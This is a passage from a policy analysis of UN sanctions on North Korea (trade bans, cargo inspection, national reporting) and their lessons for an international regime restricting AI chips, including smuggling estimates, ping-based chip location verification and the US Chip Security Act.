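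The Council's figures for lost income can overstate the damage to North Korea. Textiles had earned the country $726 million in 2016, but much of this money only passed through it. Chinese manufacturers sent cloth, machines and even buttons to North Korea, where workers sewed the clothes. North Korea kept mainly the payment for labor, so the ban cost it much less than the trade statistics suggest.

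Work abroad was a more direct source of income for the North Korean government. Nearly 100,000 North Koreans worked in other countries, including about 50,000 in China and 30,000 in Russia, and the government took more than $500 million a year from their wages, according to London Korean Links' *UN Security Council Resolution 2397 on North Korea* (2017). Resolution 2371 stopped states from increasing the number of work permits. Resolution 2375 banned new permits but let existing contracts run out. Resolution 2397 ordered states to send the workers home by December 22, 2019, except for refugees and others whom international law protects from return.

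In less than five months, three resolutions went from limiting growth in the number of North Korean workers abroad to requiring their expulsion. In September, 38 North had warned that a ban on workers would be hard to enforce and might drive the business underground, where employers could abuse them more.

### What won the Chinese and Russian votes

China and Russia could have vetoed any of the five resolutions. The United States won their support largely by dropping its harshest demands and protecting Chinese and Russian projects.

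Russia delayed the vote on resolution 2270 for several days in 2016. It obtained an exemption for its railway to Rajin, permission for foreign airliners to refuel in North Korea, and the removal of one arms dealer's representative from the sanctions list, according to RFE/RL's *Russia Carved Out Exceptions To North Korean Sanctions*. RFE/RL also credits Russia with the livelihood exemption. The Congressional Research Service credits China, and both countries had reasons to want it.

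The first American draft of resolution 2375 was much harsher than the text that passed. It included a complete oil embargo, a freeze on Kim Jong Un's personal assets, authority to use force against suspected smuggling ships, and the expulsion of all North Korean workers. The final text had none of these. It also exempted existing Chinese hydroelectric projects with North Korea from the ban on joint ventures.

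These concessions fit what the two governments wanted. Beijing wanted to stall the nuclear program without causing North Korea to collapse, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report in FPRI's *Benjamin Katzeff Silberstein Quoted in the Wall Street Journal* (2017). A fuel cap served that purpose, but an oil embargo might not have. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) held that Russia would go along with sanctions as long as it still appeared to be a critical player.

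Fear of American secondary sanctions, which penalize foreign companies for trading with a sanctioned country, may also have kept China from using its veto. Washington could have used a veto to justify imposing these sanctions widely. 38 North raised this possibility but did not know what the two governments had agreed in private.

### The veto of May 2022

In Resolution 2397, the Council promised that it "will take action to restrict further the export to the DPRK of petroleum" if North Korea launched another missile of intercontinental range. By late May 2022, the United States had counted six such launches that year, and it asked the Council to act on that promise.

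The American draft would have cut the cap on oil supplies to North Korea by 25%, banned tobacco shipments to the country and frozen the assets of the Lazarus Group, a hacking group that reportedly works for North Korean intelligence. Washington had first proposed a 50% cut, but reduced it after other members worried about the effect on civilians, according to Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea)* (2022). Thirteen members voted for the draft on May 26, but China and Russia vetoed it.

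The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Tightening Sanctions Regime* (2022) records that China's ambassador argued that sanctions would not solve the problem and that the United States had failed to reciprocate when North Korea eased tensions in 2018. Russia's ambassador called tighter sanctions inhumane. The two countries had already proposed easing existing sanctions.

CSIS's *Russia's Veto* (2024) attributes Russia's later obstruction to North Korea's support for its war in Ukraine. That support explains less about the May 2022 vote, because the first reported arms deliveries came several months afterward. North Korea's missiles were no less dangerous than in 2017, so the more likely causes seem to be Russia's break with the West after the invasion that February and China's growing rivalry with the United States.

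The promise failed because it required another resolution, which any permanent member could veto. The Council could instead have written the next step into resolution 2397, for example by lowering the cap to 375,000 barrels after the next launch. Someone would still have had to confirm the launch, and China might have refused such a clause even in 2017. But if a resolution on AI only promises to respond to the next violation, that response could be blocked by a veto in the same way.

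### A ban by customs chapter

North Korea cannot legally import AI hardware. Resolution 2397 bans supplying it with "all industrial machinery (HS codes 84 and 85)". HS is the Harmonized System, which customs authorities worldwide use to classify goods. Computers and servers fall in chapter 84, and electronic chips in chapter 85. A lawyer might dispute whether a server is industrial machinery, but the listed codes cover both chapters in full.

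The ban on machinery, vehicles and metals affected about 30% of North Korea's 2016 imports, worth nearly $1.2 billion, according to the Hong Kong news site CRNTT.

A chapter ban avoids many of the problems of a control list. It needs no limit on chip speed, so manufacturers cannot evade it by designing slower chips. It also needs few updates, because chips designed after 2017 have the same customs code as older ones. Customs officers can check the code without knowing anything about AI, though exporters can still lie about what they are shipping.

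But the two chapters cover a large part of modern industry, including water pumps, refrigerators and sewing machines in chapter 84 and telephones and electric heaters in chapter 85. The Council could accept such a broad ban for a country that already had little legal trade. A similar ban on a large economy would also hurt its suppliers, who would lose that country's whole market for machinery and electronics.

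### Sectoral measures on AI

A resolution against an AI program could ban trade in a narrower sector, such as all data center equipment. This would stop purchases of new AI chips, but also of the servers that hospitals, banks and telephone networks need. The Council might therefore prefer an annual quota, modeled on the fuel cap.

An annual import quota suits fuel better than chips, because a country burns its fuel and must buy more, while chips work for years. If the Council let a country import 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips a year, the first 100, running at half their rated 8-bit speed, would need about 117 days to perform 10^24 operations, MIRI's proposed limit for a training run. After five years the country would have 500 chips, which could perform that many operations in about 23 days. The Council would therefore need to limit the total number of chips in the country, and someone would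 have to count them there.

A ban on power hardware, such as transformers and generators, would work only against the largest data centers. Each H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the chips in a cluster just under the American limit for rented computing power need about half a megawatt:

758 × 700 watts ≈ 531 kilowatts

A large hospital can easily use as much power as a small data center, so suppliers could not keep that much power from a data center without also denying it to hospitals and factories. A data center that needs a thousand times more power would be easier to single out, but the target of the sanctions could still make its own equipment or take electricity from other users.

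Cloud services are more like fuel, since customers have to keep renting computing power. The Council could cap the total number of operations that foreign providers sell to a country and require monthly reports, as it did for refined fuel. With a cap of 10^23 operations a year, a training run of 10^24 would use up ten years' quota. Providers would have to identify customers from the sanctioned country, but North Koreans already use false identities to get jobs abroad. A complete ban on cloud services would be simpler, but it would also cut off e-mail, medical records and ordinary business software.

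The closest counterpart to the coal ban would be for states to prohibit their companies from buying access to a targeted developer's AI models. This would deprive the developer of foreign revenue without cutting off electricity or hospital servers. It would do little if the developer had enough customers at home or a government willing to cover its costs.

Seismographs detect a nuclear test and radar detects a missile launch, so the Council had a clear, public reason to pass each new resolution when it did. A prohibited training run produces no such signal, so members who wanted to avoid a vote could dispute whether it had happened.

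### The cost to civilians

North Koreans were already poor when the Council restricted their country's trade. Resolution 2397 cites a UN finding that 41% of them were undernourished. It states that the sanctions are not intended to harm civilians, and lets the 1718 Committee exempt aid case by case.

This protection depends on all fifteen committee members agreeing. By the time the committee was due to exempt them, aid projects by UNICEF and other organizations had been waiting since the first half of 2025, according to Newswav's *UN Security Council to exempt sanctions on humanitarian aid for North Korea*. The delay clearly harmed aid work, but its effect on people's health is harder to measure because North Korea closed its border in January 2020 and the last foreign UN staff left the following year. The committee is still at fault for holding up medical equipment or water pumps, even if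 the United States is right to blame North Korea's government for spending on weapons instead of its people.

Fuel caps can also hurt civilians, because a government that controls the remaining fuel can supply the army first. During the 2022 negotiations, some Council members noted that the existing cap already gave North Korea less oil than it needed. They feared that a deeper cut would harm the population rather than the weapons programs.

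In December 2022 the Council voted fourteen to none, with one abstention, to adopt resolution 2664, which created a standing exception for humanitarian work. It lets specified aid organizations make payments and supply goods that would otherwise violate a UN asset freeze. According to HLS PILAC (2023), a Harvard Law School program, the exception also applies to future sanctions regimes unless the Council decides otherwise, so it would cover an asset freeze on an AI developer from the start.

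But resolution 2664 covers only asset freezes. The 1718 Committee confirmed in a notice from the United Nations (2023) that aid groups still need its permission for anything the sectoral bans prohibit. An aid group may pay a North Korean bank whose assets are frozen for an aid project without the committee's permission, but it needs permission to import a refrigerator for vaccines.

The American draft of May 2022 would have eased this problem by directing the committee to exempt whole categories of aid goods, subject to conditions. China and Russia vetoed the draft, which also contained new sanctions. A resolution on AI could include category exemptions from the beginning, covering ordinary computers, telephone equipment and hospital systems that contain no advanced AI chips. Without them, a single committee member could delay a hospital's server indefinitely.

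## Cargo inspection, interdiction at sea and the tracking of AI chips

By the end of 2017, Security Council resolutions banned almost all coal shipments out of North Korea. The Council has no navy or customs service to enforce its resolutions, so it relied on member states to search cargo, and between 2009 and 2017 it gave them increasingly wide powers to do so.

### From reasonable grounds to compulsory seizure

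The first resolutions only asked states to inspect suspicious cargo, and the last one ordered them to seize ships.

| Resolution | Place | Condition | What the Council asks of states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1874 (2009) | Ports and airports | Reasonable grounds to suspect the cargo | "Calls upon" them to inspect |
| 1874 (2009) | High seas | Reasonable grounds and the flag state's consent | "Calls upon" them to inspect |
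| 2094 (2013) | Ports and airports | Reasonable grounds to suspect the cargo | Must inspect |
| 2270 (2016) | Ports and airports | None | Must inspect all cargo to and from North Korea |
| 2375 (2017) | High seas | Reasonable grounds and the flag state's consent | "Calls upon" them to inspect; new penalties if the flag state refuses |
| 2397 (2017) | Ports | Reasonable grounds to suspect the ship | Must seize the ship |
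| 2397 (2017) | Territorial waters | Reasonable grounds to suspect the ship | May seize the ship |

Until 2016, governments could avoid searching a container by saying they had no grounds for suspicion. Resolution 2270 requires them to inspect cargo going to or from North Korea whether or not they suspect a violation. The rule also covers goods moving between two other countries if a North Korean firm brokered the sale. But cargo with a false destination can still pass as ordinary trade.

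Resolution 2375 increased the penalty for refusing an inspection at sea. If the 1718 Committee designates a ship over a refusal, the flag state must deregister it, and an unregistered ship has trouble buying insurance or entering ports. But a single committee member can block the designation.

Three months later, resolution 2397 covered ships in a state's own ports and in its territorial waters, which extend up to 12 nautical miles from the coast. A state needs nobody's consent to act there. The resolution also meant that smugglers could lose their ships. Earlier resolutions had mainly put the cargo at risk, so an owner who lost one load could send the same ship for another.

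### Flag-state consent

On the high seas, only a ship's flag state normally has jurisdiction over it. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets a foreign warship board without consent in only a few cases, such as piracy, slave trading or a ship with no nationality. Smuggling coal or missile parts is not one of them. The rule protects ordinary trade, because without it any navy could stop any merchant ship it distrusted.

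The Council can override this rule and has done so elsewhere. In 1966 it authorized Britain to stop tankers taking oil to Rhodesia, by force if necessary, and in 1990 it let navies halt shipping to and from Iraq. In June 2016 it allowed states to inspect ships off Libya that they suspected of carrying arms, if they first made a good-faith effort to get the flag state's consent.

The Security Council never authorized forcible boarding of ships to enforce its North Korea sanctions, as it had off Libya. The United States dropped that power from its draft of resolution 2375. The risks were much greater than off Libya. North Korea had announced in 2009 that it would treat any blockade as an act of war, and many of the suspected transfers took place in the East China Sea, where an American boarding party might have met Chinese crews close to China's coast. Forcible boarding would also have brought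 the Council close to the military measures of Article 42, which China and Russia had kept out of every North Korea resolution.

### The Wise Honest and the fuel tankers

The best-known seizure under the sanctions began in a port state's waters. The Wise Honest, a North Korean bulk carrier of about 17,000 tons, loaded coal at the port of Nampo in March 2018. It had not broadcast its identity and position since August 2017. Indonesian authorities stopped it on April 2 with about 25,500 tonnes of coal on board, worth roughly $3 million.

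Indonesia held the ship for over a year. In May 2019, the US Department of Justice announced that the United States had taken possession of it, its first seizure of a North Korean cargo ship for violating sanctions. American prosecutors could act because the ship's operators had sent more than $750,000 through American banks in connection with the coal shipment. A US court later ordered the ship forfeited, but an Indonesian court released the coal to a broker, who had it loaded onto another vessel.

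Losing the Wise Honest hurt North Korea, since it was one of the country's largest bulk carriers. But the final seizure depended on American law and a payment in dollars. If the operators had paid in another currency, Indonesia would have had to decide what to do with the ship.

Fuel smugglers avoid port inspections by tying two tankers together in open water and pumping the fuel across, so the foreign tanker never enters a North Korean port. Resolution 2375 banned such transfers with North Korean ships. The United States nevertheless counted at least 148 deliveries of refined fuel to North Korea by tanker between January 1 and August 18, 2018. American officials could not measure how full the tankers were, so they calculated a range. If each was a third full, the deliveries came to more than 800,000 barrels. If they were nearly full, the total was about 2.27 million. Even the lower estimate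 exceeded the cap for the whole year, 500,000 barrels, by at least 60%.

The panel of experts reported in March 2019 that these transfers had increased massively. One transfer, worth about $5.7 million, involved more than 57,600 barrels, over a tenth of the annual cap. Ships and aircraft from several countries patrolled the area and photographed many transfers, but the receiving tankers usually belonged to North Korea, which would not consent to a boarding. China and Russia asked for more evidence and kept the committee from declaring that the cap had been reached.

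### How smugglers move AI chips

The coal on the Wise Honest was worth about as much as 96 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Those chips would fit into twelve servers weighing around 130 kilograms each, or 1.6 tonnes in total, which can travel as ordinary air freight. Resolution 2270 requires states to refuse take-off, landing and overflight to any plane they have reasonable grounds to believe is carrying banned goods to North Korea. But a few crates of servers on a scheduled flight between two Asian trade hubs would not give a state reasonable grounds to believe this.

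Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told Tavenner in an October 2026 interview, *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that American companies design most AI chips but have them made abroad, where US police cannot easily intervene. A chip may then pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user, and any of them can divert it. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a common pattern in which a shell company legally imports chips into a country such as Malaysia, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000.

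Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Together, those chips have as much computing power as one or two of the world's leading AI supercomputers had in early 2026. The eight-chip servers needed to hold them would weigh about 7,300 tonnes in total, roughly the amount of cargo Hong Kong's airport handles in half a day.

Researchers estimate the number of smuggled AI chips in two steps. Indictments and press investigations have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, and the chips in those schemes set a minimum. Epoch AI, a research group, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, then use statistical models to estimate how many more went undetected. The total depends heavily on this second step. Suppose investigators know of 50,000 smuggled chips. The true total is 100,000 if half of all smuggled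 chips go undetected, but 500,000 if 90% do. CNAS estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a median of 140,000.

Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, traced the chips through Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company filings, and identified three likely routes into China: purchases by universities, shipments through Southeast Asia, and $4.6 billion worth of imports by a company already under American scrutiny. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, also reached Russia in six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

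Governments have prosecuted some suspected chip smugglers. In October 2025 a Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty to smuggling after exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips with falsified shipping papers. Singapore charged three men with fraud that year, reportedly over chips bound for the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

Nvidia long denied that its chips were being diverted, and in 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On December 3, 2026, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Senators asked in particular about Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that US officials have investigated since 2024 and that denies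 wrongdoing. Huang said Nvidia had learned at some point that Megaspeed did not want Nvidia to look into some of the chips in Megaspeed's data centers.

*‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed in May 2025, and that Nvidia stopped selling to the company a month later. According to Nvidia, the department had neither put Megaspeed on the Entity List nor formally warned Nvidia about it. According to the Republican majority, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, could not tell House members in an 11-hour interview how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed.

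Smuggling on this scale still left China short of chips, but a sanctioned country with a small AI program would need far fewer. If such a country received 1% of the estimated 450,000 chips, and all were H100s running at half their rated 8-bit speed, it could reach the limit of 10^24 operations in MIRI's proposed ban in less than three days. An embargo would therefore have to be much tighter than current American controls to enforce that limit.

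### Locating a chip by the delay of its reply

Location verification means checking, technically or physically, that a chip is where its exporter or owner says it is. GPS is poorly suited to this because data center walls block the signals and GPS readings are easy to fake. US authorities have secretly put tracking devices into shipments they considered high-risk, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). This can work for selected shipments, but not for every server that leaves a factory.

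Most proposals instead measure how quickly a chip replies to a message. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, set out the method in 2024 in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*. A typical check works like this:

1. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip an unpredictable number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back.
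3. The server checks the signature, which shows that this particular chip replied, and records how long the exchange took.
4. The delay gives the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal took at most half that time in each direction:

10 ÷ 2 = 5 milliseconds

5 × 200 = 1,000 kilometers

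The chip is therefore within 1,000 kilometers of the server. Suppose its owner says it is in Singapore, where the server also stands. Shenzhen, the Chinese electronics hub, is about 2,600 kilometers away, so a chip there would need at least this long to reply:

2 × 2,600 ÷ 200 = 26 milliseconds

A chip that replies in 10 milliseconds cannot be in Shenzhen, but a reply in 40 milliseconds would not prove that the chip was in China, because busy networks and indirect cables also cause delays. Each measurement gives only the chip's maximum distance from the server, but replies to several servers can narrow down its location.

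The method is harder to use near a border. Hanoi is about 140 kilometers from China, so a server there would have to receive a reply within 1.4 milliseconds to prove that a chip was still in Vietnam. Even a short detour in the network could make an honest owner fail that test. IAPS put the accuracy of such methods at 10 to 1,000 kilometers. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) gives CSET's best case as about 20 miles, or 32 kilometers. That is enough to tell Singapore from Shenzhen, but not to detect that a chip has moved to another building in the same city.

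The method would be cheap compared with the trade it polices. IAPS thought that a software-only system could cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, if it only had to check that chips were not in restricted countries. Transformer reports a larger IAPS estimate for a network near the world's main data centers, of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each:

100 × $25,000 = $2.5 million

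500 × $25,000 = $12.5 million

Even the higher figure is less than a tenth of the value of the chips in the Hsu case.

### What CSET found

In September 2026, CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* compared five kinds of location verification: physical inspections, inspections by mail, inspections by video, inventory software and geolocation. It assessed whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and delay measurements, which CSET calls ping-based verification, met all four criteria. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the team also simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them.

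CSET expects pings to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but not to stop it. It says it cannot tell how many smugglers the extra cost would deter, and it thinks the debate has neglected significant shortcomings in the method. IAPS warned that technically advanced adversaries could manipulate the results. A small trading company probably couldn't do this, but a government with a nuclear program might, and UN sanctions usually target governments of that kind.

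Another limitation is that a chip can only reply when it has power and a network connection. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, notes that pings reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, which is when smugglers usually divert them. Customs inspection covers some of that gap. After delivery, a chip that never replies may be in China, or it may still be in a box in Kuala Lumpur because the building meant to house it is delayed. Somebody must keep a register of every chip and its intended location to notice that a chip hasn't replied.

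CSET recommends that a single organization track each chip, even when it changes owners. This could be the export control office BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. A third party certified by BIS should run the servers, since a chip designer has little reason to look hard for its own lost sales. Inspectors would follow up suspicious cases in person. This arrangement seems sensible, but it cannot recover chips that have already reached a hostile country. The information would then be useful mainly for finding out who sold them and stopping further deliveries.

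### The Chip Security Act

In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would make location checks mandatory. The original bill covered chips and computers listed under entries 3A090 and 4A090 of the U.S. export control list. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill would also have required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

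The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 is more flexible. The Commerce Department would choose among software, firmware, hardware and physical methods, including periodic audits at the customer's site. It would have a year to impose the requirement, instead of the 180 days in the original bill. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that a data center could hide evidence before an audit it knew was coming, so inspections should be random or at very short notice. The criticism is fair, but the department could still require such inspections itself.

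The bill now has a good chance of becoming law. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed on December 3 to attach it to the annual defense bill along with two other chip bills. Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, and Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century. One of the other chip bills would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, and the other would restrict chipmaking equipment. The final text had not come out by December 4, so the deadline and the choice of methods could still change.

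Chip companies have opposed the bill for most of its history. In July 2025, industry groups told Congress that its tracking requirements were burdensome and asked for a feasibility review first. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, recalls Nvidia's representatives saying "yeah, of course we can do this" in private technical discussions, though they never put it in writing.

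Nvidia's own actions have since weakened the claim that tracking is infeasible. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that on November 30 the company announced it would require neoclouds (newer companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software. The software already covers more than 100,000 chips and estimates their locations from server data and signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia gave no start date, and it would be checking its own customers, the conflict of interest that CSET wants to avoid.

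The industry's concern about foreign trust is more serious. Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's chips in 2025, and other governments might also prefer a supplier whose products do not report to an American server. Nvidia argues that kill switches, which would allow chips to be disabled remotely, would also give hackers a way in (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips*, 2025), but the Chip Security Act does not require them. Measuring delay also does not expose the data a chip is processing. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says companies would keep the location data and alert the authorities only if they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Customers abroad may still worry that Congress will ask for more later, and IAPS itself suggested that regulators might one day disable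 or slow down chips whose location they could not verify.

A chip's location also does not show who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. Location checks would therefore not replace the November rule on rented chips.

### Consent on land

Avellar suggests that governments could use the same checks to monitor a future international agreement on AI. Landmark servers can ping a chip without its host government's permission, as long as the network lets the messages through. But if the reply looks suspicious, inspectors would need that government's consent to enter the data center, just as a navy needs the flag state's consent to board a ship.

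A Security Council resolution on AI could adapt resolution 2375's rule on refused inspections. A country that refused an inspection would have to let another agreed body examine the chips within a fixed number of days. If it refused that too, all states would have to stop supplying it with AI chips until it allowed the inspection. The penalty should be automatic, so that no single committee member could block it. The penalty would work best on countries that wanted to buy more chips. North Korea would lose nothing by refusing, because it already cannot legally import any.

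## National enforcement and the reports states fail to send

Only officials with legal powers can inspect a ship or a data center, and the UN has no such officials of its own. A Security Council ban works in a country only if the government writes it into domestic law and officials use that law. To enforce the ban on dual-use goods, for example, a government needs a licensing office that can refuse an export, customs officers who can open and seize cargo, and a criminal penalty that its courts will apply. If one of these is missing, a trader may violate a binding resolution without breaking any local law.

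### What the Council asks for

The Security Council cannot observe most national enforcement, so it asks governments to describe it. *The Value of Reporting* (Atwood, Giezendanner and Timmermans, 2023) identifies eight North Korea resolutions that tell every state to report on how it has carried them out, and calls this a legal obligation. But according to *North Korea Sanctions* (2015) by GAO, Congress's audit agency, the first three of these resolutions only "call upon" states to report. A government that did not report under those three arguably broke no rule.

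States report by letter to the 1718 Committee, which publishes the letters. They may cover several resolutions in one letter. In its checklist, the committee asks for the laws, regulations and procedures that put each measure into effect. In a useful report, a state might cite the section of its customs act that allows seizures and name the agency that issues export licenses.

### How many states reported

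| Resolution | Deadline after adoption | States that had reported | Date of count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1718 (2006) | 30 days | 92 | April 2015 |
| 1874 (2009) | 45 days | 80 | April 2015 |
| 2094 (2013) | 90 days | 37 | April 2015 |
| 2270 (March 2016) | 90 days | 111 | End of 2018 |
| 2321 (November 2016) | 90 days | 102 | End of 2018 |
| 2371 (August 2017) | 90 days | 84 | End of 2018 |
| 2375 (September 2017) | 90 days | 83 | End of 2018 |
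| 2397 (December 2017) | 90 days | 66 | End of 2018 |

The 2015 figures come from a GAO country list. GAO also found that 94 states had filed no reports under any of the first three resolutions. The 2018 figures come from the committee's annual report (United Nations, 2018).

States had less time to report on the newest resolutions, which explains part of the decline after resolution 2270. But late reports arrived slowly. Security Council Report's *DPRK Sanctions Fact Sheet* counted 60 reports on resolution 2397 in early August 2018, more than four months after the deadline, and only six more came in by the end of the year.

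By October 2022, 130 of the 192 states other than North Korea had reported at least once, as Atwood and colleagues found. Most governments reported either on nearly everything or on nothing, with 69 covering seven or eight resolutions and 62 covering none. The regions differed widely:

| Region | States | Reported at least once | Share of all 670 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 43 | 43 | 44% |
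| Asia | 46 | 39 | 31% |
| Americas | 35 | 20 | 13% |
| Africa | 54 | 24 | 8% |
| Oceania | 14 | 4 | 3% |

### How strong national controls are

Albright, Burkhard and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the controls themselves in *The Peddling Peril Index (PPI) 2023/2024*. They scored 200 countries and territories on 104 indicators, mostly about nuclear-related trade. The average was 579 points out of 1,300, up from 546 in the 2021 edition. France came first with 1,083 and the United States second with 1,075, while 121 of the 200 got less than half the points.

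Governments did better at passing laws than at enforcing them. Together they earned 63% of the available points for legislation, 42% for enforcement, and 30% for stopping the payments behind illegal trade. Even the legislation score overstates how strong the laws are, since only 76 countries had an export control law that the researchers considered comprehensive.

The index relies on public information, some of which comes from governments' descriptions of their own systems. The researchers checked the original texts of export control laws where they could, but it is much harder to check from outside whether customs officers inspect shipments.

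### Why governments don't report

In early 2016 the panel of experts blamed a lack of political will, inadequate laws, poor understanding of the resolutions and low priority, according to an Associated Press story carried by KSL. These problems need different remedies, but some of the same evidence points to more than one of them.

Poor and unstable countries are less likely to report. Atwood and colleagues found that 52 of 59 high-income states had reported at least once, compared with 10 of 27 low-income states. Of the 50 least fragile states, 48 had reported, compared with 22 of the 49 most fragile. But a report can be a short letter, and Eritrea, Sudan, Mozambique and Togo covered all eight resolutions, so lack of capacity probably explains weak enforcement better than it explains the failure to report. Committee members told GAO that some states have poor customs and border services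 because these are expensive to run.

A government without an export control law has little to report, but some governments with suitable laws don't report either. Zambia passed a non-proliferation act in 2018 and had filed no reports by October 2022. Namibia passed one in 2014 and did not report until 2017.

There is fairly strong evidence that some states don't report because they give it a low priority. North Korea's seven nearest neighbors reported on all eight resolutions, while the next 13 nearest averaged four. African states reported most often on resolution 2270, perhaps because it extended the arms embargo to small arms, which worry many of them at home. But governments can misjudge which sanctions affect them. Between 2010 and 2021, the panel's reports identified 150 entities linked to North Korea in 38 of Africa's 54 countries. Ugandan officials said they hadn't realized that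 the sanctions prohibited the police training their government was buying from North Korea.

Unwillingness to report is the hardest cause to prove, because a reluctant government can always claim it lacks staff. Officials and diplomats already had trouble distinguishing unwillingness from lack of staff in 2010, according to a summary published with *U.N. Report Raises Concerns about North Korea Sanctions* (Charbonneau, 2010). Some failures to report do look self-serving. *Lax enforcement weakens U.N. sanctions on nuclear North Korea* (Military Times, 2016) noted that compliance was lowest in Africa, a growing market for cheap North Korean weapons. But China and Russia, the states critics most often accuse of undermining the sanctions, have reported on every resolution.

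### Whether help made a difference

If lack of capacity were the main reason states fail to report, assistance should have produced many more reports. The committee listed 25 to 30 countries where outreach seemed most promising, and the panel sent 95 reminder letters. In 2015, GAO recommended that the State Department work with the Council to get states technical help. Congress required a strategy for this in February 2016, and the department delivered it in June 2017. GAO then marked its recommendation as implemented but published no figure on whether reporting had improved.

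The number of states that had never reported fell from 111 in June 2010 to 94 in April 2015 and 62 in October 2022. About 3.5 states a year reported for the first time before GAO's recommendation, and about 4.3 a year did afterward. North Korea's three nuclear tests in 2016 and 2017, and the resolutions that followed, could easily explain this small increase.

Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004 to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists, has a much better reporting record. In its early years, 67 states had yet to report, according to UN News' *More than 100 reports due to UN anti-terror panels not yet submitted*, but today only about ten have not. Its committee keeps a file on each state's laws, which gives governments a reason to correct gaps. The resolution also names no target country, so a government can report without offending a trading partner.

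### Why a filed report proves little

In many reports, the government only asserts that it has "taken all measures required" or has passed the resolution on to its ministries. Others list treaties the country has joined instead of laws that customs officers could apply. Atwood and colleagues also found little follow-up after a state's first report on a resolution. The committee tells the Council how many reports it has received but not how good they are.

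A state can report on sanctions without enforcing them well. China filed ten reports, often detailed, yet the panel found far more sanctions evasion there than in any other Asian country. Uganda has filed more reports than any other low-income state. In March 2019, after 111 states had reported on the resolution that closed North Korean bank branches, the panel still described financial sanctions as among the "most poorly implemented", according to The Diplomat's *UN Panel* (2019).

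A missing report isn't proof of failure either, as Zambia's law suggests. The reports are much more useful for finding countries that need help than for catching governments that know what to write to satisfy the committee.

### Fewer governments at the source of AI chips

An embargo on AI hardware would depend on far fewer governments to control supply. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the leading AI chips and earned about 70% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in 2025. ASML in the Netherlands is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced circuits. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all high-bandwidth memory, and Japanese companies dominate the markets for several kinds of chipmaking equipment and chemicals.

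Most of these governments have strong controls. In the index by Albright and colleagues, the Netherlands scored 1,024, Japan 1,008 and South Korea 1,004. Taiwan is not in the top 50, perhaps partly because the index gives up to 100 points for joining treaties and supplier groups, many of which exclude it. China, which has its own chip industry, is not in the top 50 either.

A resolution on AI could collect data from a few chip suppliers instead of relying on written reports from 193 governments. Each supplier could report the number, recipients and serial numbers of the chips it shipped every quarter, and each importing country could report what had arrived. If Taiwan recorded 50,000 chips sent to Malaysia and Malaysia could account for only 40,000, investigators would know to look for the other 10,000. Two governments could still agree to falsify their figures, but a single government could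 no longer meet its reporting duty with a vague assurance.

### Resale hubs and data-center hosts

Chips spread out after they leave the factory. Oxford researchers counted 32 countries with AI data centers in 2025, and more are building them. The United Arab Emirates plans a campus in Abu Dhabi that would use five gigawatts, enough power for several million H100s. The November 2026 US rule singles out five other countries as leak risks. Here is how all six did on two measures of nuclear-related controls:

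| Country | Rank and score in the index | Reports on resolutions 1718, 1874 and 2094 by April 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 5th, 1,041 | All three |
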